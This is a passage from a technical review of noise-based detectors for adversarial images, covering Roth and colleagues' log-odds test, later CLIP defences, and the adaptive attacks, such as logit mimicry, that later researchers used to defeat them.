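The means and spreads come from clean images alone. The logistic correctors need adversarial images, and Roth and colleagues trained them on PGD inputs. They call the detection test and the simple correction rule "completely attack agnostic", because neither formula refers to a particular attack.

According to their appendix, Roth and colleagues used held-out clean and adversarial images to choose the thresholds that gave the highest detection rate while keeping false positives below a set limit. Clean images are enough to enforce the limit, but there are many ways to divide the permitted false positives among 90 thresholds, and adversarial images are used to find the division that catches the most attacks.

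Their published code uses a simpler rule. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) report in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* that the code compares the standardised score with the 99.9% point of a normal distribution, about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Setting this cutoff requires no adversarial images. If clean scores followed the normal distribution, each rival's score would exceed the cutoff by chance 0.1% of the time, so nine rivals would produce a false positive rate of at most 0.9%. With ImageNet's 999 rivals, the same cutoff could flag most clean images unless the scores tended to rise and fall together.

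*Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes a version of the test built around a classifier, which improved detection.

### Results against PGD

The main experiments used an attacker who was unaware of the defence and ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. Detection stayed nearly constant between 10 and 1,000 steps.

| Data | Network | Detection rate | False positive rate |
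|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 99.6% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet | VGG11 | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

These are strong results for a test that doesn't change the network. On CIFAR-10, detection improved as the networks became more complex. But even at the best false positive rate, 0.2%, about one alarm in twenty would be real if only 100 of a million inputs were adversarial.

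The logistic correctors also recovered most of the true labels on CIFAR-10. Roth and colleagues did not report corrected accuracies for ImageNet because of the computation required. They compared the corrected networks with networks trained on adversarial inputs:

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on clean images: ordinary / corrected / adversarially trained | Accuracy on PGD inputs: ordinary / corrected / adversarially trained |
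|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 96.2% / 96.0% / 87.3% | 2.6% / 92.7% / 55.2% |
| 7-layer network | 93.8% / 93.6% / 82.2% | 3.9% / 89.5% / 44.4% |
| 4-layer network | 73.5% / 71.0% / 68.2% | 14.5% / 67.6% / 40.4% |

Correction appears far better than adversarial training on both counts, but the two defences faced different kinds of attack. The attack on the adversarially trained network targeted the defended network itself, while the attack on the corrected network targeted only the original classifier and ignored the noise test. The comparison therefore shows how well correction works when the attacker doesn't expect it. Correction lowers clean accuracy only slightly, whether or not the attacker expects it.

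Roth and colleagues weakened the attack by reducing its budget and, separately, by deleting a random share of its pixel changes. Weaker attacks were harder to detect, but they also fooled the classifier less often. These two effects roughly balanced across the range they tried, so the corrected accuracy stayed fairly steady.

### Other attacks and feature squeezing

To test whether the method depended on the PGD inputs used to train the correctors, Roth and colleagues tried two other attacks on the 7-layer network. They raised the limit on false positives from 1% to 5% for these tests.

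| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Detection rate | False positive rate | Corrected accuracy, clean | Corrected accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with an L2 budget | 96.1% | 1.0% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 91.6% | 4.8% | 89.7% | 77.9% |

Roth and colleagues call this a slight decrease in performance, which is fair for PGD but understates the drop for Carlini-Wagner. The test missed about one Carlini-Wagner input in twelve while flagging nearly one clean image in twenty. At the stricter false-positive limit used for the main results, it would presumably have missed more. Correction also reduced the network's accuracy on clean images by four percentage points. Roth and colleagues think calibrating the method on L2 attacks would help, which is plausible, but a defender can calibrate only on known attacks.

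They also compared the noise test with feature squeezing, which checks a prediction against predictions for simplified copies of the image.

| Data and attack | Feature squeezing: detected (false positives) | Noise test: detected (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ PGD | 55% (under 5%) | 99% (under 1%) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 Carlini-Wagner | 100% (under 5%) | 91.6% (4.8%) |
| ImageNet, L∞ PGD | 64% (5%) | 99% (1%) |

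The corrected accuracies on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. Under PGD, the noise test reached 92% and feature squeezing 56%. Under Carlini-Wagner, feature squeezing did better than the noise test, with 83% compared to 77.9%.

Roth and colleagues took the feature squeezing figures from the original paper, which used different networks, so the comparison is not controlled. They had also calibrated the noise test on PGD. The 44-point gap on CIFAR-10 is probably too large for these differences to explain, but the smaller gap on Carlini-Wagner inputs could depend on them. The two detectors seem to have different weaknesses, since the noise test did better against the larger changes that PGD makes.

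### Tests by other researchers

Raghuram and colleagues ran the published code alongside several other detectors on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of house-number photos. Their main tests used deliberately faint attacks, including PGD with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of what Roth and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The noise test did well in some cases and failed in others. Their own new detector, which combines evidence from all the network's layers, did better in almost every case on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

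Raghuram and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they varied the strength of the attacks. The noise test outperformed all the other detectors against Carlini-Wagner inputs on CIFAR-10. They suggest that this is because the attack shifts the log-odds of a pair of classes, which is what the test measures. This result is compatible with the weaker one in the original paper, since a detector can rank first and still miss many inputs, and about three quarters of these attacks used a κ above zero, which produces more confident mistakes. Against PGD of varying strength, the test's performance was again inconsistent across data sets.

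Results also differed between data sets in *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020), which tested nine defences against attackers who couldn't see the network's weights. The attackers trained a stand-in network on the defended system's answers, made adversarial images on the stand-in and submitted them. The researchers measured how much more often the defended system handled these images correctly than an undefended network did. The noise test gained an average of 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, across attackers with between 1% and 100% of the training data.

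On CIFAR-10, the noise test was one of only two defences to gain more than 25 points under any attack by the attacker with all the training data. Mahmood and colleagues point out that a working detector also gives such an attacker less information. When the system flags an image, it returns no class label, so the attacker can't use that image to train the stand-in. The tiny gain on Fashion-MNIST shows that a defender can't assume the test will work on a new data set, even after measuring new means and spreads.

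### What the test costs

Each noisy copy requires one forward pass, in which the network computes its logits from an image. With 256 copies for each of ten noise sources, checking one image takes 2,560 passes in addition to the original one. Tramèr and colleagues, who evaluated a version with ten sources, call this extremely computationally intensive. A 20-step PGD attack takes only about 20 forward and 20 backward passes, so checking an image this way takes far more computation than attacking it.

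The defender must also measure the means and spreads once for each network. With the same noise, this would take 128 million passes for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. After that, the arithmetic on the scores takes almost no computation.

In the comparison by Raghuram and colleagues, the noise test took 143 minutes per round of testing on CIFAR-10, while the other detectors took between half a minute and 50 minutes. It took 34 minutes on the smaller network for SVHN and 7 minutes on the one for MNIST, where one other detector was slower.

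Roth and colleagues found no large drop in performance when they used fewer copies and only the best combination of noise type and strength, which made the test about ten times faster. Each score is an estimate, and using fewer copies makes it less precise. If the change in log-odds varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of 0.03 with 256 copies and 0.18 with eight. In the dog and cat example, an error of 0.18 would shift the score by about 0.35. The cat score would still pass its threshold easily, but a borderline image could fall on either side of the threshold.

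### Choosing the noise, and a version for medical images

The noise must disturb the attacker's changes without disturbing clean images too much. The best strength varies with the network and the attack. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) compared strengths from 0.01 to 0.05 on medical images. A strength of 0.03 was the best general choice, but 0.01 worked best against DeepFool, which makes smaller changes than the other attacks. Too little noise can also cause false alarms in a test that flags suspiciously stable inputs. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) replaced such a weak-noise test in a vision-language model with one that uses stronger noise, and accuracy on clean images rose from 61.7% to 73.2%.

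Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used a much simpler noise test than the one from 2019. Their networks take a chest X-ray, brain scan or photograph of the retina and give a single probability that the patient is ill. Because there are only two classes, the test needs no table of class pairs, and the corrected label can only be the other class. They add noise eight times, take the median change in the probability, and flag the image if that median exceeds two standard deviations of the changes seen on clean images. Across three networks, three sets of images and four attacks, the average detection rate was 94.8%, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for the fast gradient sign method on retinal images.

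These averages leave out images that the network had already misclassified and attacks that failed. For one network on chest X-rays, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also report a detection rate of 86.1% on all 624 test images, including failed attacks. The rate was 98.0% on the 429 images that the network had originally classified correctly with high confidence.

A test that measures probabilities instead of log-odds could miss a very confident adversarial input, even if noise changes its log-odds considerably. For example, if noise reduces the log-odds in favour of "healthy" from 9 to 7, the probability falls only from 99.99% to 99.91%. The experiments would not have revealed this weakness, because the iterative attacks stopped as soon as the predicted class changed. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not try an attack that takes their test into account, though they argue that attackers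 cannot adapt to it.

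## Why noise should push an adversarial input back towards its true class

The noise test assumes that an attack moves an image's features in one particular direction and that noise moves them part of the way back. Roth and colleagues support this assumption with three short proofs, a conjecture and measurements on CIFAR-10. Later studies examined much the same effect in CLIP, a larger model that matches images with text, and found that it depends heavily on the strength of the noise.

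### The line between two classes

Let y* be an image's true class and z the class that the attacker wants. The log-odds of z against y* are

$$f_{y^*,z}(x) = \langle w_z - w_{y^*}, \phi(x) \rangle,$$

so the features matter only through their position along one line, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

Suppose a network has two features. An image has the features (3, 1), the weights for "dog" are (2, 1) and the weights for "cat" are (1, 3). Dog's logit is 7 and cat's is 6, so the log-odds of cat against dog are −1. Cat's weights minus dog's are (−1, 2). Adding (−0.2, 0.4) to the features, a small step in that direction, brings both logits to 7. Adding (2, 1) instead, a step five times as long at right angles to that direction, raises both logits by 5 and leaves the log-odds at −1.

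The first proposition generalises this example. If an attacker could change the features directly, the best change would be a multiple of w_z − w_{y*}. The proof splits any change into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it. The second part has no effect on the log-odds, so the attacker can drop it. The proof assumes that the remaining part is still within the attacker's limit. This is true for a limit on straight-line distance, but not always for a separate limit on each feature. For example, if each feature can change by at most 1, the change (1, 1) is allowed, but its part along the direction (2, 1) is (1.2, 0.6), which exceeds the limit on the first feature.

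According to the second proposition, no attack can change the label from y* to y by moving the features away from y along the line between the two classes. The log-odds of y against y* are at most zero before the attack and at least zero afterwards, so the change in the features, Δφ, must satisfy ⟨w_y − w_{y*}, Δφ⟩ ≥ 0. This condition holds for every successful attack, but it is weak, because a change almost at right angles to the line can also satisfy it.

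### From features to pixels

Real attackers can change only pixels, so they need a pixel change that produces the feature change they want. For small changes, the two are related by the Jacobian J, a table of how much each feature changes when each pixel changes. Inverting J to find the right pixel change tends to be numerically unstable. A simpler method, borrowed from robot arm control, uses the transpose of J. For each pixel, it adds up the pixel's effects on the features, weighting each effect by how much the attacker wants that feature to change.

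The third proposition is that a small enough step of this kind always brings the features closer to the goal, unless the step is zero. If the wanted change is Δφ and the pixel step is εJᵀΔφ, the squared distance that remains is

$$\|\Delta\phi - \epsilon J J^\top \Delta\phi\|^2 = \|\Delta\phi\|^2 - 2\epsilon\,\|J^\top \Delta\phi\|^2 + \text{terms of order } \epsilon^2.$$

The middle term reduces the distance, and it outweighs the remaining terms when ε is small.

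Gradient attacks take almost the same step as the one in the third proposition. By the chain rule, the gradient of a cost with respect to the pixels is Jᵀ times its gradient with respect to the features. If the attacker is aiming for class y and the true class y* is still far ahead, the gradient with respect to the features is close to w_{y*} − w_y. To lower the cost, the attacker therefore moves the pixels along Jᵀ(w_y − w_{y*}), which is the proposition's step with the ideal feature change as its goal. PGD with an L∞ budget uses only the sign of each pixel's entry, but the same proof works for that step. Gradient attacks should therefore move the features along the ideal line, although the proposition does not limit how far the features move away from that line.

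### Where the proofs stop

The three propositions describe only how an attack moves the features, but the test depends on the effect of noise added afterwards. If the features changed in strict proportion to the pixels, symmetric random noise would have no average effect on the log-odds, because each noise pattern is as likely as its opposite and the two would shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. The average shift that the test measures must therefore come from the network's curvature, which the propositions leave out.

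Roth and colleagues fill this gap with the conjecture that common attacks overfit, meaning that the pixel change works well only on the exact image for which the attacker computed it. Adding noise to an adversarial image gives the same result as adding the attacker's change to a noisy original, since the order of addition doesn't matter. A good network should tolerate the noise on the original. If the attacker's change works less well on the noisy original than on the clean one, the log-odds should move back towards the true class.

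They also conjecture that the directions in which an attack works form a narrow cone that starts near the original image. If a wide range of directions worked, attackers would find them easily and random noise would often change the label, but ordinary networks tolerate noise. If the cone is narrow, a step sideways from an adversarial image would leave it. Experiments are needed to check whether real networks have such cones.

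### Measurements on CIFAR-10

To look for a cone, Roth and colleagues plotted the average probability of the true class on flat slices through the space of images. One axis of each slice ran from the original image through the adversarial one and beyond, and the other ran in a random perpendicular direction. The adversarial image lay in a wedge, called the adversarial cone, where the true class had a low probability. This probability rose on both sides of the wedge, but in the direction of the attack it stayed low even at ten times the distance between the original and adversarial images. In this averaged sense, the true class surrounds the adversarial image, although noise alone generally doesn't restore the right label.

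Attacks also moved the features much further than random noise of about the same size, and more of that movement was along the difference between two classes' weights. The comparison favoured the noise, because the researchers used whichever pair of classes fitted it best but measured the attack only along the direction from the true class to the wrong one.

In the most relevant measurement, noise moved the features of adversarial images further along the line between the true and wrong classes than it moved the features of clean images along any line between their true class and another class. This is direct evidence that noise moves adversarial features in a characteristic direction, at least for PGD inputs on the experiments' default 7-layer CIFAR-10 network.

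Roth and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that noise changes the predicted class of adversarial images because they lie very close to a decision boundary. Adversarial images were slightly further from the nearest boundary than natural ones, with mean distances of 0.37 and 0.27 as measured with DeepFool. On average, the predicted class changed 43% of the way from the original to the adversarial image, and the rest of the PGD perturbation moved the image deeper into the wrong class. These results rule out the simpler explanation for PGD but not for attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, such as DeepFool.

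They also compared each adversarial image's distance to its original with its distance to the nearest other image in the data. At a budget of 8/255 the ratio averaged 0.075, so the original was about 13 times closer. They therefore expected noise to move the features towards the original's class. But the ratio reflects the size of the attack more than any special property of adversarial images. It fell roughly in proportion to the budget, to 0.039 at 4/255 and 0.021 at 2/255, and a random change of the same size would give a similar figure.

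Adding noise to an adversarial image moves it further from the original. An image has so many pixels that a random pattern is almost at right angles to the attacker's change, so noise of the same size as that change increases the distance from the original by about 41%. Any return towards the true class happens in the features, and depends on how the network processes the noisy image.

### Stable under weak noise

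CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of short texts such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest match. The texts' features serve as the weight vectors w, so the argument about the line between two classes also applies to CLIP. The first results on how CLIP responds to noise seemed to contradict the idea that adversarial images are fragile.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured how far random noise n moves the features, relative to their length:

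$$\tau = \frac{\|\phi(x+n) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}.$$

Xing and colleagues compared clean images with adversarial images made with PGD on 16 data sets, using 100 randomly chosen images from each. With noise of 1/255 or 4/255, the features of adversarial images moved unusually little, which they call "false stability". By contrast, Wu and colleagues reported in 2021 that small noise disturbs adversarial images more than clean ones, but they studied networks trained on adversarial inputs.

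False stability doesn't directly contradict the measurements on CIFAR-10, because τ measures how far an image's features move in any direction, while the log-odds measure movement along one line. The features can move a short distance and still move consistently towards the true class. But weak noise makes a consistent direction hard to detect. In a smooth network, halving weak noise halves the typical movement of the features but cuts the average shift in log-odds to about a quarter, so the remaining movement is mostly random.

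False stability has been observed, but its cause is unproven. Xing and colleagues argue that random noise has little effect on an attacked image because an attack follows the direction in which the classification error rises fastest, and random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. This doesn't follow, because random noise has only a tiny component in any single direction, whether the image is clean or attacked. For small noise, the movement is approximately Jn, so the average squared movement depends on the sum of all the squared entries of J. Their argument doesn't show that this sum is smaller at the attacked image.

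Xing and colleagues used τ to decide which images to repair. If τ is below 0.2, their defence searches for a small change to the image that moves its features as far as possible. This raised average accuracy against PGD with a budget of 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, and reduced accuracy on clean images from 61.5% to 59.8%. The attacker did not know about the defence. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker who knew about the defence could account for it, but they give no results for such an attack.

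*ATAC* (2025) points out that moving the features away from a wrong position does not necessarily move them towards the right one. The weak-noise signal may also be unreliable. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) found that the defence's accuracy on clean and adversarial images fluctuated with the strength of the repair, and suggests that the test does not reliably distinguish the two kinds of image.

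### Unstable under strong noise

Xing and colleagues had already noticed that the features of adversarial images begin to move disproportionately as noise gets stronger. *Beyond False Stability* examined this effect in detail. Under weak noise, the features of adversarial images moved slightly less than those of clean images, but under stronger noise they moved much further. The same reversal occurred with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and changes to colour and geometry.

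The features of the noisy adversarial images also ended up in a revealing place. As the noise increased from 4/255 to 48/255, they moved steadily towards the features of clean images with the same amount of noise. With strong noise, the two groups overlapped in a two-dimensional plot. This suggests a simple account of the characteristic direction. Let δ be the attacker's change and η the noise. If the noise is strong enough to cancel the effect of δ, then φ(x + δ + η) is about the same as φ(x + η), and the movement of the adversarial image's features is

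$$\phi(x+\delta+\eta) - \phi(x+\delta) \approx [\phi(x+\eta) - \phi(x)] - [\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of noise on a clean image, which varies with the noise pattern. The second is the shift that the attack caused, which is the same for every pattern. Noisy copies of an adversarial image therefore share a movement that reverses the attack's shift. This shared movement is small when the noise is weak, because weak noise leaves most of the attack's effect in place.

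If noise cancels the attack, it should also restore many correct labels. In *Beyond False Stability*, uniform noise of 48/255, twelve times the attack's budget, raised accuracy on adversarial images from almost zero to 60.5%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to about 65%. Treating only the images flagged by a strong-noise test avoided most of this loss, although the test flagged 9.7% of clean images, which would be a high false positive rate for a detector used on its own.

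Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, built a test that uses both ends of the noise range. It measures the movement under noise of 32/255, subtracts the movement under noise of 4/255, and divides by the length of the original features:

$$\tau = \frac{\|\phi(x+\delta_1) - \phi(x)\| - \|\phi(x+\delta_0) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|},$$

where δ₁ is the strong noise and δ₀ the weak noise. The test treats an image as adversarial if the result is above 0.32.

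Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean image moves by 0.25 under weak noise and 0.45 under strong noise, while an adversarial one moves by 0.10 and 0.70. Subtracting the weak-noise movement from the strong-noise movement gives scores of 0.20 and 0.60, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. The scores differ by 0.40, while the movements under strong noise alone differ by 0.25, because the subtraction also counts the adversarial image's false stability under weak noise as a sign of an attack.

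The test is one part of a defence that adds noise chosen for each image and averages predictions over flipped and cropped copies. Against PGD with a budget of 1/255, the whole defence raised CLIP's average accuracy from 2.7% to 55.1%. To measure the contribution of the test, Deng and colleagues replaced it with the weak-noise test of Xing and colleagues and left the rest unchanged:

| Test used in the defence | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on clean images (PGD runs) |
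|---|---|---|---|
| Two noise levels | 55.1% | 56.9% | 60.4% |
| Weak noise only | 46.7% | 10.4% | 58.4% |

The large drop under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, suggests that false stability is much less reliable for its images than for those made with basic PGD. Deng and colleagues did not include a version with only strong noise in this comparison, so it is unclear how much the subtraction contributes. The attackers did not know about the defence in any of these tests.

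### A direction back to the true class

The tests on CLIP described so far measure how far the features move. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also measured the direction. Their method, Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD), makes 31 altered copies of each image by cropping, blurring, compression, added noise and other changes. It keeps the 16 copies for which CLIP's prediction is most certain, and calculates how far and in what direction each copy's features have moved from those of the input. The average of these 16 movements is the estimated direction back to the true class.

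The DB-score measures how well the movements agree. It is the average cosine of the angle between each movement and the estimated direction. If every movement is within 30 degrees of that direction, the score is at least 0.866. Sixteen movements of equal length, all at right angles to one another, would score 0.25. If the score is above 0.8, DBD treats the image as adversarial, moves its features in the estimated direction 2.5 times as far as the average movement, and classifies the result.

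Liu and colleagues compared the estimated direction with the direction from the adversarial image's features to those of the original image, which a real defender would not have. On five data sets, the average cosine between the two was between 0.94 and 0.96, an angle of less than 21 degrees. The cosine between the estimated direction and the direction to the centre of the true class was between 0.89 and 0.93. For undefended CLIP under PGD, this is strong evidence that altering an adversarial image moves its features back towards those of the original.

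The altered copies generally don't move the features far enough. Across 15 data sets and three attack settings, moving the features by the average amount gave 34.8% accuracy on adversarial images, and moving them 2.5 times as far gave 92.1%. The copies therefore appear to shift the features in the right direction but undo only part of the attack.

On ten data sets, DBD labelled 93.8% of adversarial images correctly but only 67.8% of clean ones. This unexpected gap arose because PGD used the true labels. Even when CLIP had already misclassified the clean image, PGD pushed its features further away from the true class. Reversing that push moves them towards the true class, so the attack provides information about the correct label that was missing from CLIP's original prediction. On five data sets, DBD gave the correct label to between 85% and 96% of the images that CLIP had originally misclassified.

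Liu and colleagues confirmed this by using CLIP's own prediction instead of the true label. Accuracy under attack then fell to about the level for clean images. They also tested a defence-aware attacker, who ran PGD through the whole of DBD, used Athalye and colleagues' approximation for the steps without a useful gradient, and averaged over the random alterations. All the figures below are for Caltech101, a set of object photographs, with an attack budget of 4/255.

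| Attack | Accuracy of CLIP alone | Accuracy with DBD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| PGD against the true label | 0.04% | 99.4% |
| PGD against CLIP's own prediction | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| PGD through the whole defence | 81.1% | 1.3% |

The last row shows that DBD gives almost no protection against an attacker who knows about it. CLIP alone classified most of these images correctly, so in most cases the defence caused the mistake. The altered copies still moved in a common direction, but that direction now pointed away from the true class, and DBD moved the features further along it. With a smaller budget of 1/255 and a different version of CLIP, accuracy under this attack was 50.8%.

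The average DB-score of these images was 0.89, and about 81% of them exceeded the threshold of 0.8. Liu and colleagues conclude that even defence-aware attacks remain detectable, but the experiment doesn't support this, because they describe no attempt by the attacker to lower the score. A high score may have helped the attacker, since DBD exaggerates the movement only when the score is above the threshold. A test of detection would need an attacker who looks for images that both fool CLIP and have a low score.

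### What the direction is a property of

The evidence doesn't support treating the characteristic direction as an inherent property of adversarial inputs. The definition of an adversarial input doesn't involve its response to noise. The second proposition applies to every successful attack, but it allows the features to move almost entirely sideways. The defence-aware attack on DBD produced inputs with a strong common direction that pointed away from the true class. The tests that follow also include adversarial inputs with no cone around them.

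When *Beyond False Stability* repeated its measurements on two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, the difference between clean and adversarial images largely disappeared. This is probably because attacks shift the features of these models less, which leaves less for noise to reverse. Noise tests of this kind therefore work best on models that are easy to fool, and making a model more robust may remove the difference that the test relies on.

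The strength of the signal also depends on the attack, even when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. The effect isn't limited to PGD. It also appeared with attacks that ignore class labels and push the image's features as far as possible from where they started. All of these attacks shift the features a long way but aren't designed to keep the shift intact under noise. When Liu and colleagues tested other attacks, they lowered the DB-score threshold to 0.6, and for the fast gradient sign method they also doubled the distance by which DBD moves the features.

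The direction in which noise moves an adversarial input's features is best understood as the reverse of the shift that a particular attack causes in a particular model. It becomes visible when the noise is strong enough to undo much of that shift. An attacker can hide it by shifting the features only as far as the attack requires, which leaves a smaller movement to detect, or by choosing a change that still works after noise is added, which removes the movement back towards the true class. The three propositions don't rule out either method.

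## How the noise tests fare against attackers who know them

Roth and colleagues also tested the log-odds test on an attacker who knows about it. The test relies on noise undoing part of the attacker's change, so this attacker looks for a change that still works after noise. At each step, the attack averages its gradient over many noisy copies of the image, using the same kind of noise as the defender. They also tried computing gradients through the test itself, but averaging worked better. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

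| Network | Detection rate | False positive rate | Corrected accuracy, clean | Corrected accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 71.4% | 4.5% | 91.7% | 56.0% |
| 7-layer network | 75.5% | 2.8% | 91.2% | 56.6% |
| 4-layer network | 81.3% | 4.1% | 69.0% | 56.5% |

The wide ResNet had the highest detection rate of the three networks, 99.1%, when the attacker didn't know about the test, but it had the lowest here. The corrected accuracies would still be impressive if they held up. Adversarial training had given the wide ResNet 55.2% accuracy under attack and 87.3% on clean images. The noise test did slightly better under attack and clearly better on clean images. For the two smaller networks, it beat adversarial training under attack by 12 and 16 percentage points. This comparison is fairer than the one with an attacker who didn't know about the test, because both attacks now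 took the defence into account.

The detector built by Roth and colleagues missed 28.6% of the attacks on the wide ResNet, so their figures don't support their claim that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector". They also compared their 71.4% detection rate with the 2% that the dropout detector achieved against Carlini and Wagner. But Roth and colleagues were attacking their own test, while Carlini and Wagner were outsiders trying to break someone else's.

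### Two outside evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the published code for the wide ResNet with the same budget of 8/255. They mainly changed the goal of the attack, giving each altered image logits like those of a clean image from another class instead of making the network as confident as possible in a wrong class. Every altered image fooled the classifier, and the test, using one source of noise, detected only 17% of them.

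With ten sources of noise, the detection rate was even lower, at 10%. Each extra source gives a clean image another chance to set off a false alarm, so the defender has to make each check more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate the same.

Tramèr and colleagues then made the attack account for the noise. The altered images still always fooled the classifier, and the detection rate fell to 0%. Altered images were now less likely to be flagged than clean ones, because a few clean images respond to noise unusually enough to fail the test, while the attacker can make every altered image respond near the middle of the normal range. The simple correction rule wouldn't help with these images either, since it changes a label only when another class exceeds its threshold.

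Researchers at the University of Washington independently developed a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* They rebuilt the test for another CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-56. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 96.6% of inputs from a standard attack. Their "logit mimicry attack" gives each altered image the logits typical of clean images in the wrong class, both with and without noise. The test detected only 0.3% of these images at the same false positive rate, and 2.2% at a rate of 5%. The budget was again 8/255, so neither evaluation needed larger changes than Roth and colleagues had allowed.

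### Instability and excess confidence

Tramèr and colleagues explain the test's failure by splitting the change in log-odds into two parts. The first is the average log-odds with noise, which is high when the prediction is unstable. The second is the lead without noise, which is high when the network is very confident.

In the dog and cat example, the parts were −0.8 and 3.0, which gave a change of 2.2 against a clean average of 0.3. Suppose the attacker instead finds an image in which dog leads cat by only 1.5, and still leads by 1.2 on average after noise. The parts are then −1.2 and 1.5, which add up to 0.3. This equals the clean average, so the standardised score is zero even though the label is still wrong.

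The attacker doesn't have to match the average this precisely. With the example's clean mean of 0.3, spread of 0.5 and threshold of 2.6, the test flags cat only when the change reaches 1.6. An image with a lead of 3.0 would pass the check for cat if more than 1.4 of that lead remained after noise. It would also have to stay within the separate limit for each of the other rival classes.

PGD and low-κ Carlini-Wagner inputs fall outside the normal range because each kind is extreme in one of the two parts. The defence-aware attack that Roth and colleagues tried reduced the instability but did not limit the lead. For example, it might give the label "dog" a lead of 9 without noise and 5 with noise. The label survives the noise, but the lead changes by 4, so the test still detects the image.

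The classifier gets an image wrong as soon as a wrong class has any lead, however the image responds to noise, so an adversarial input doesn't need to be extreme in either respect. The Washington researchers argue more broadly that a network can classify well even if clean and adversarial images respond to noise in the same way, so the difference is not fundamental to either. Their measurements support this. When they plotted the neighbourhood of their mimicry images, they found no adversarial cone, and the images were nearly as stable under noise as clean ones. However much noise they added, the true class never became the most likely on average.

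Tramèr and colleagues also point out that the two parts are directly related in logistic regression, which predicts from a single weighted sum of the pixels. There, both confidence and resistance to noise depend on an image's distance from the decision boundary, so an attacker who makes the confidence normal also makes the resistance to noise normal. The link is probably looser in a deep network. That would explain why their first attack, which imitated only the logits computed without noise, still left 17% of images detectable.

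### What different noise strengths reveal

The Washington researchers repeated their tests at four noise strengths, measured as the standard deviation of the noise relative to the brightness range. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. The middle attack averages over noisy copies, as Roth and colleagues did.

| Noise strength | Standard attack | Attack averaged over noise | Mimicry attack |
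|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 96.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| 500% | 96.9% | 77.6% | 0.0% |

In the last row, noise at 500% of the brightness range turns nearly every pixel value fully dark or fully bright, so almost nothing of the picture remains. The log-odds with noise must then be about the same for every image, so the test can measure almost nothing except the lead without noise. It still caught 96.9% of inputs from the standard attack, which had aimed for confident mistakes. At this strength, the test is mostly detecting overconfidence, since it can hardly be detecting a movement back towards the true class.

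This would also explain the middle column. Averaging over ruined pictures gives the attacker almost no information, so the detection rate fell only to 77.6%. At a strength of 5%, the picture stays recognizable and stability matters more, so averaging alone reduced the detection rate from 96.6% to 3.6%. The 3.6% figure depends heavily on the threshold, since the test caught 48.8% of the same images when the defender accepted 5% false positives. The mimicry attack controls both parts and succeeded at every strength.

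### Retraining on the new attacks

A defender could respond by training a detector on the attacks that got through. The Washington researchers had already replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network whose twenty inputs are the image's ten logits and their averages under noise. This network can detect anomalies other than a shift towards the true class. Trained on standard attacks, it detected 99.9% of them at a false positive rate of 1% with the 5% noise. But it detected at most 1.6% of mimicry images at any noise strength, even at a false positive rate of 5%.

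They then trained the detector on mimicry images and attacked the new detector. In a further experiment, they repeated this for 25 rounds, each time training on fresh images optimised against the current detector. All detection rates below are for 5% false positives and 5% noise.

| Detector | Mimicry attack | Attack that also targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on mimicry images | 62.7% | 1.7% |
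| Trained over 25 rounds | 83.1% | 2.9% |

The 62.7% shows that mimicry images do leave a trace in the logits, possibly because the attack aims all of them at the class average, while real images are spread around it. But the attack didn't depend on this trace, just as it hadn't depended on the response to noise, and a new attack removed it.

The researchers conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial inputs. Their experiment covers one small detector, one classifier and one data set, so it doesn't prove this in general, but the defender would probably face the same difficulty in other setups. The detector reads only twenty numbers, and the attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values to make those numbers look normal. The attacker also moves last, since the defender has to finish the detector before anyone attacks it.

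### A second check on the distance to the boundary

The log-odds test adds instability and confidence, so a low value of one can make up for a high value of the other. A detector that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2019 checks the two separately. It first adds random noise and flags the input if the class probabilities change too much. It then attacks the input and counts the steps needed to change the label. Clean images are easy to attack, so an input that takes too many steps is suspicious.

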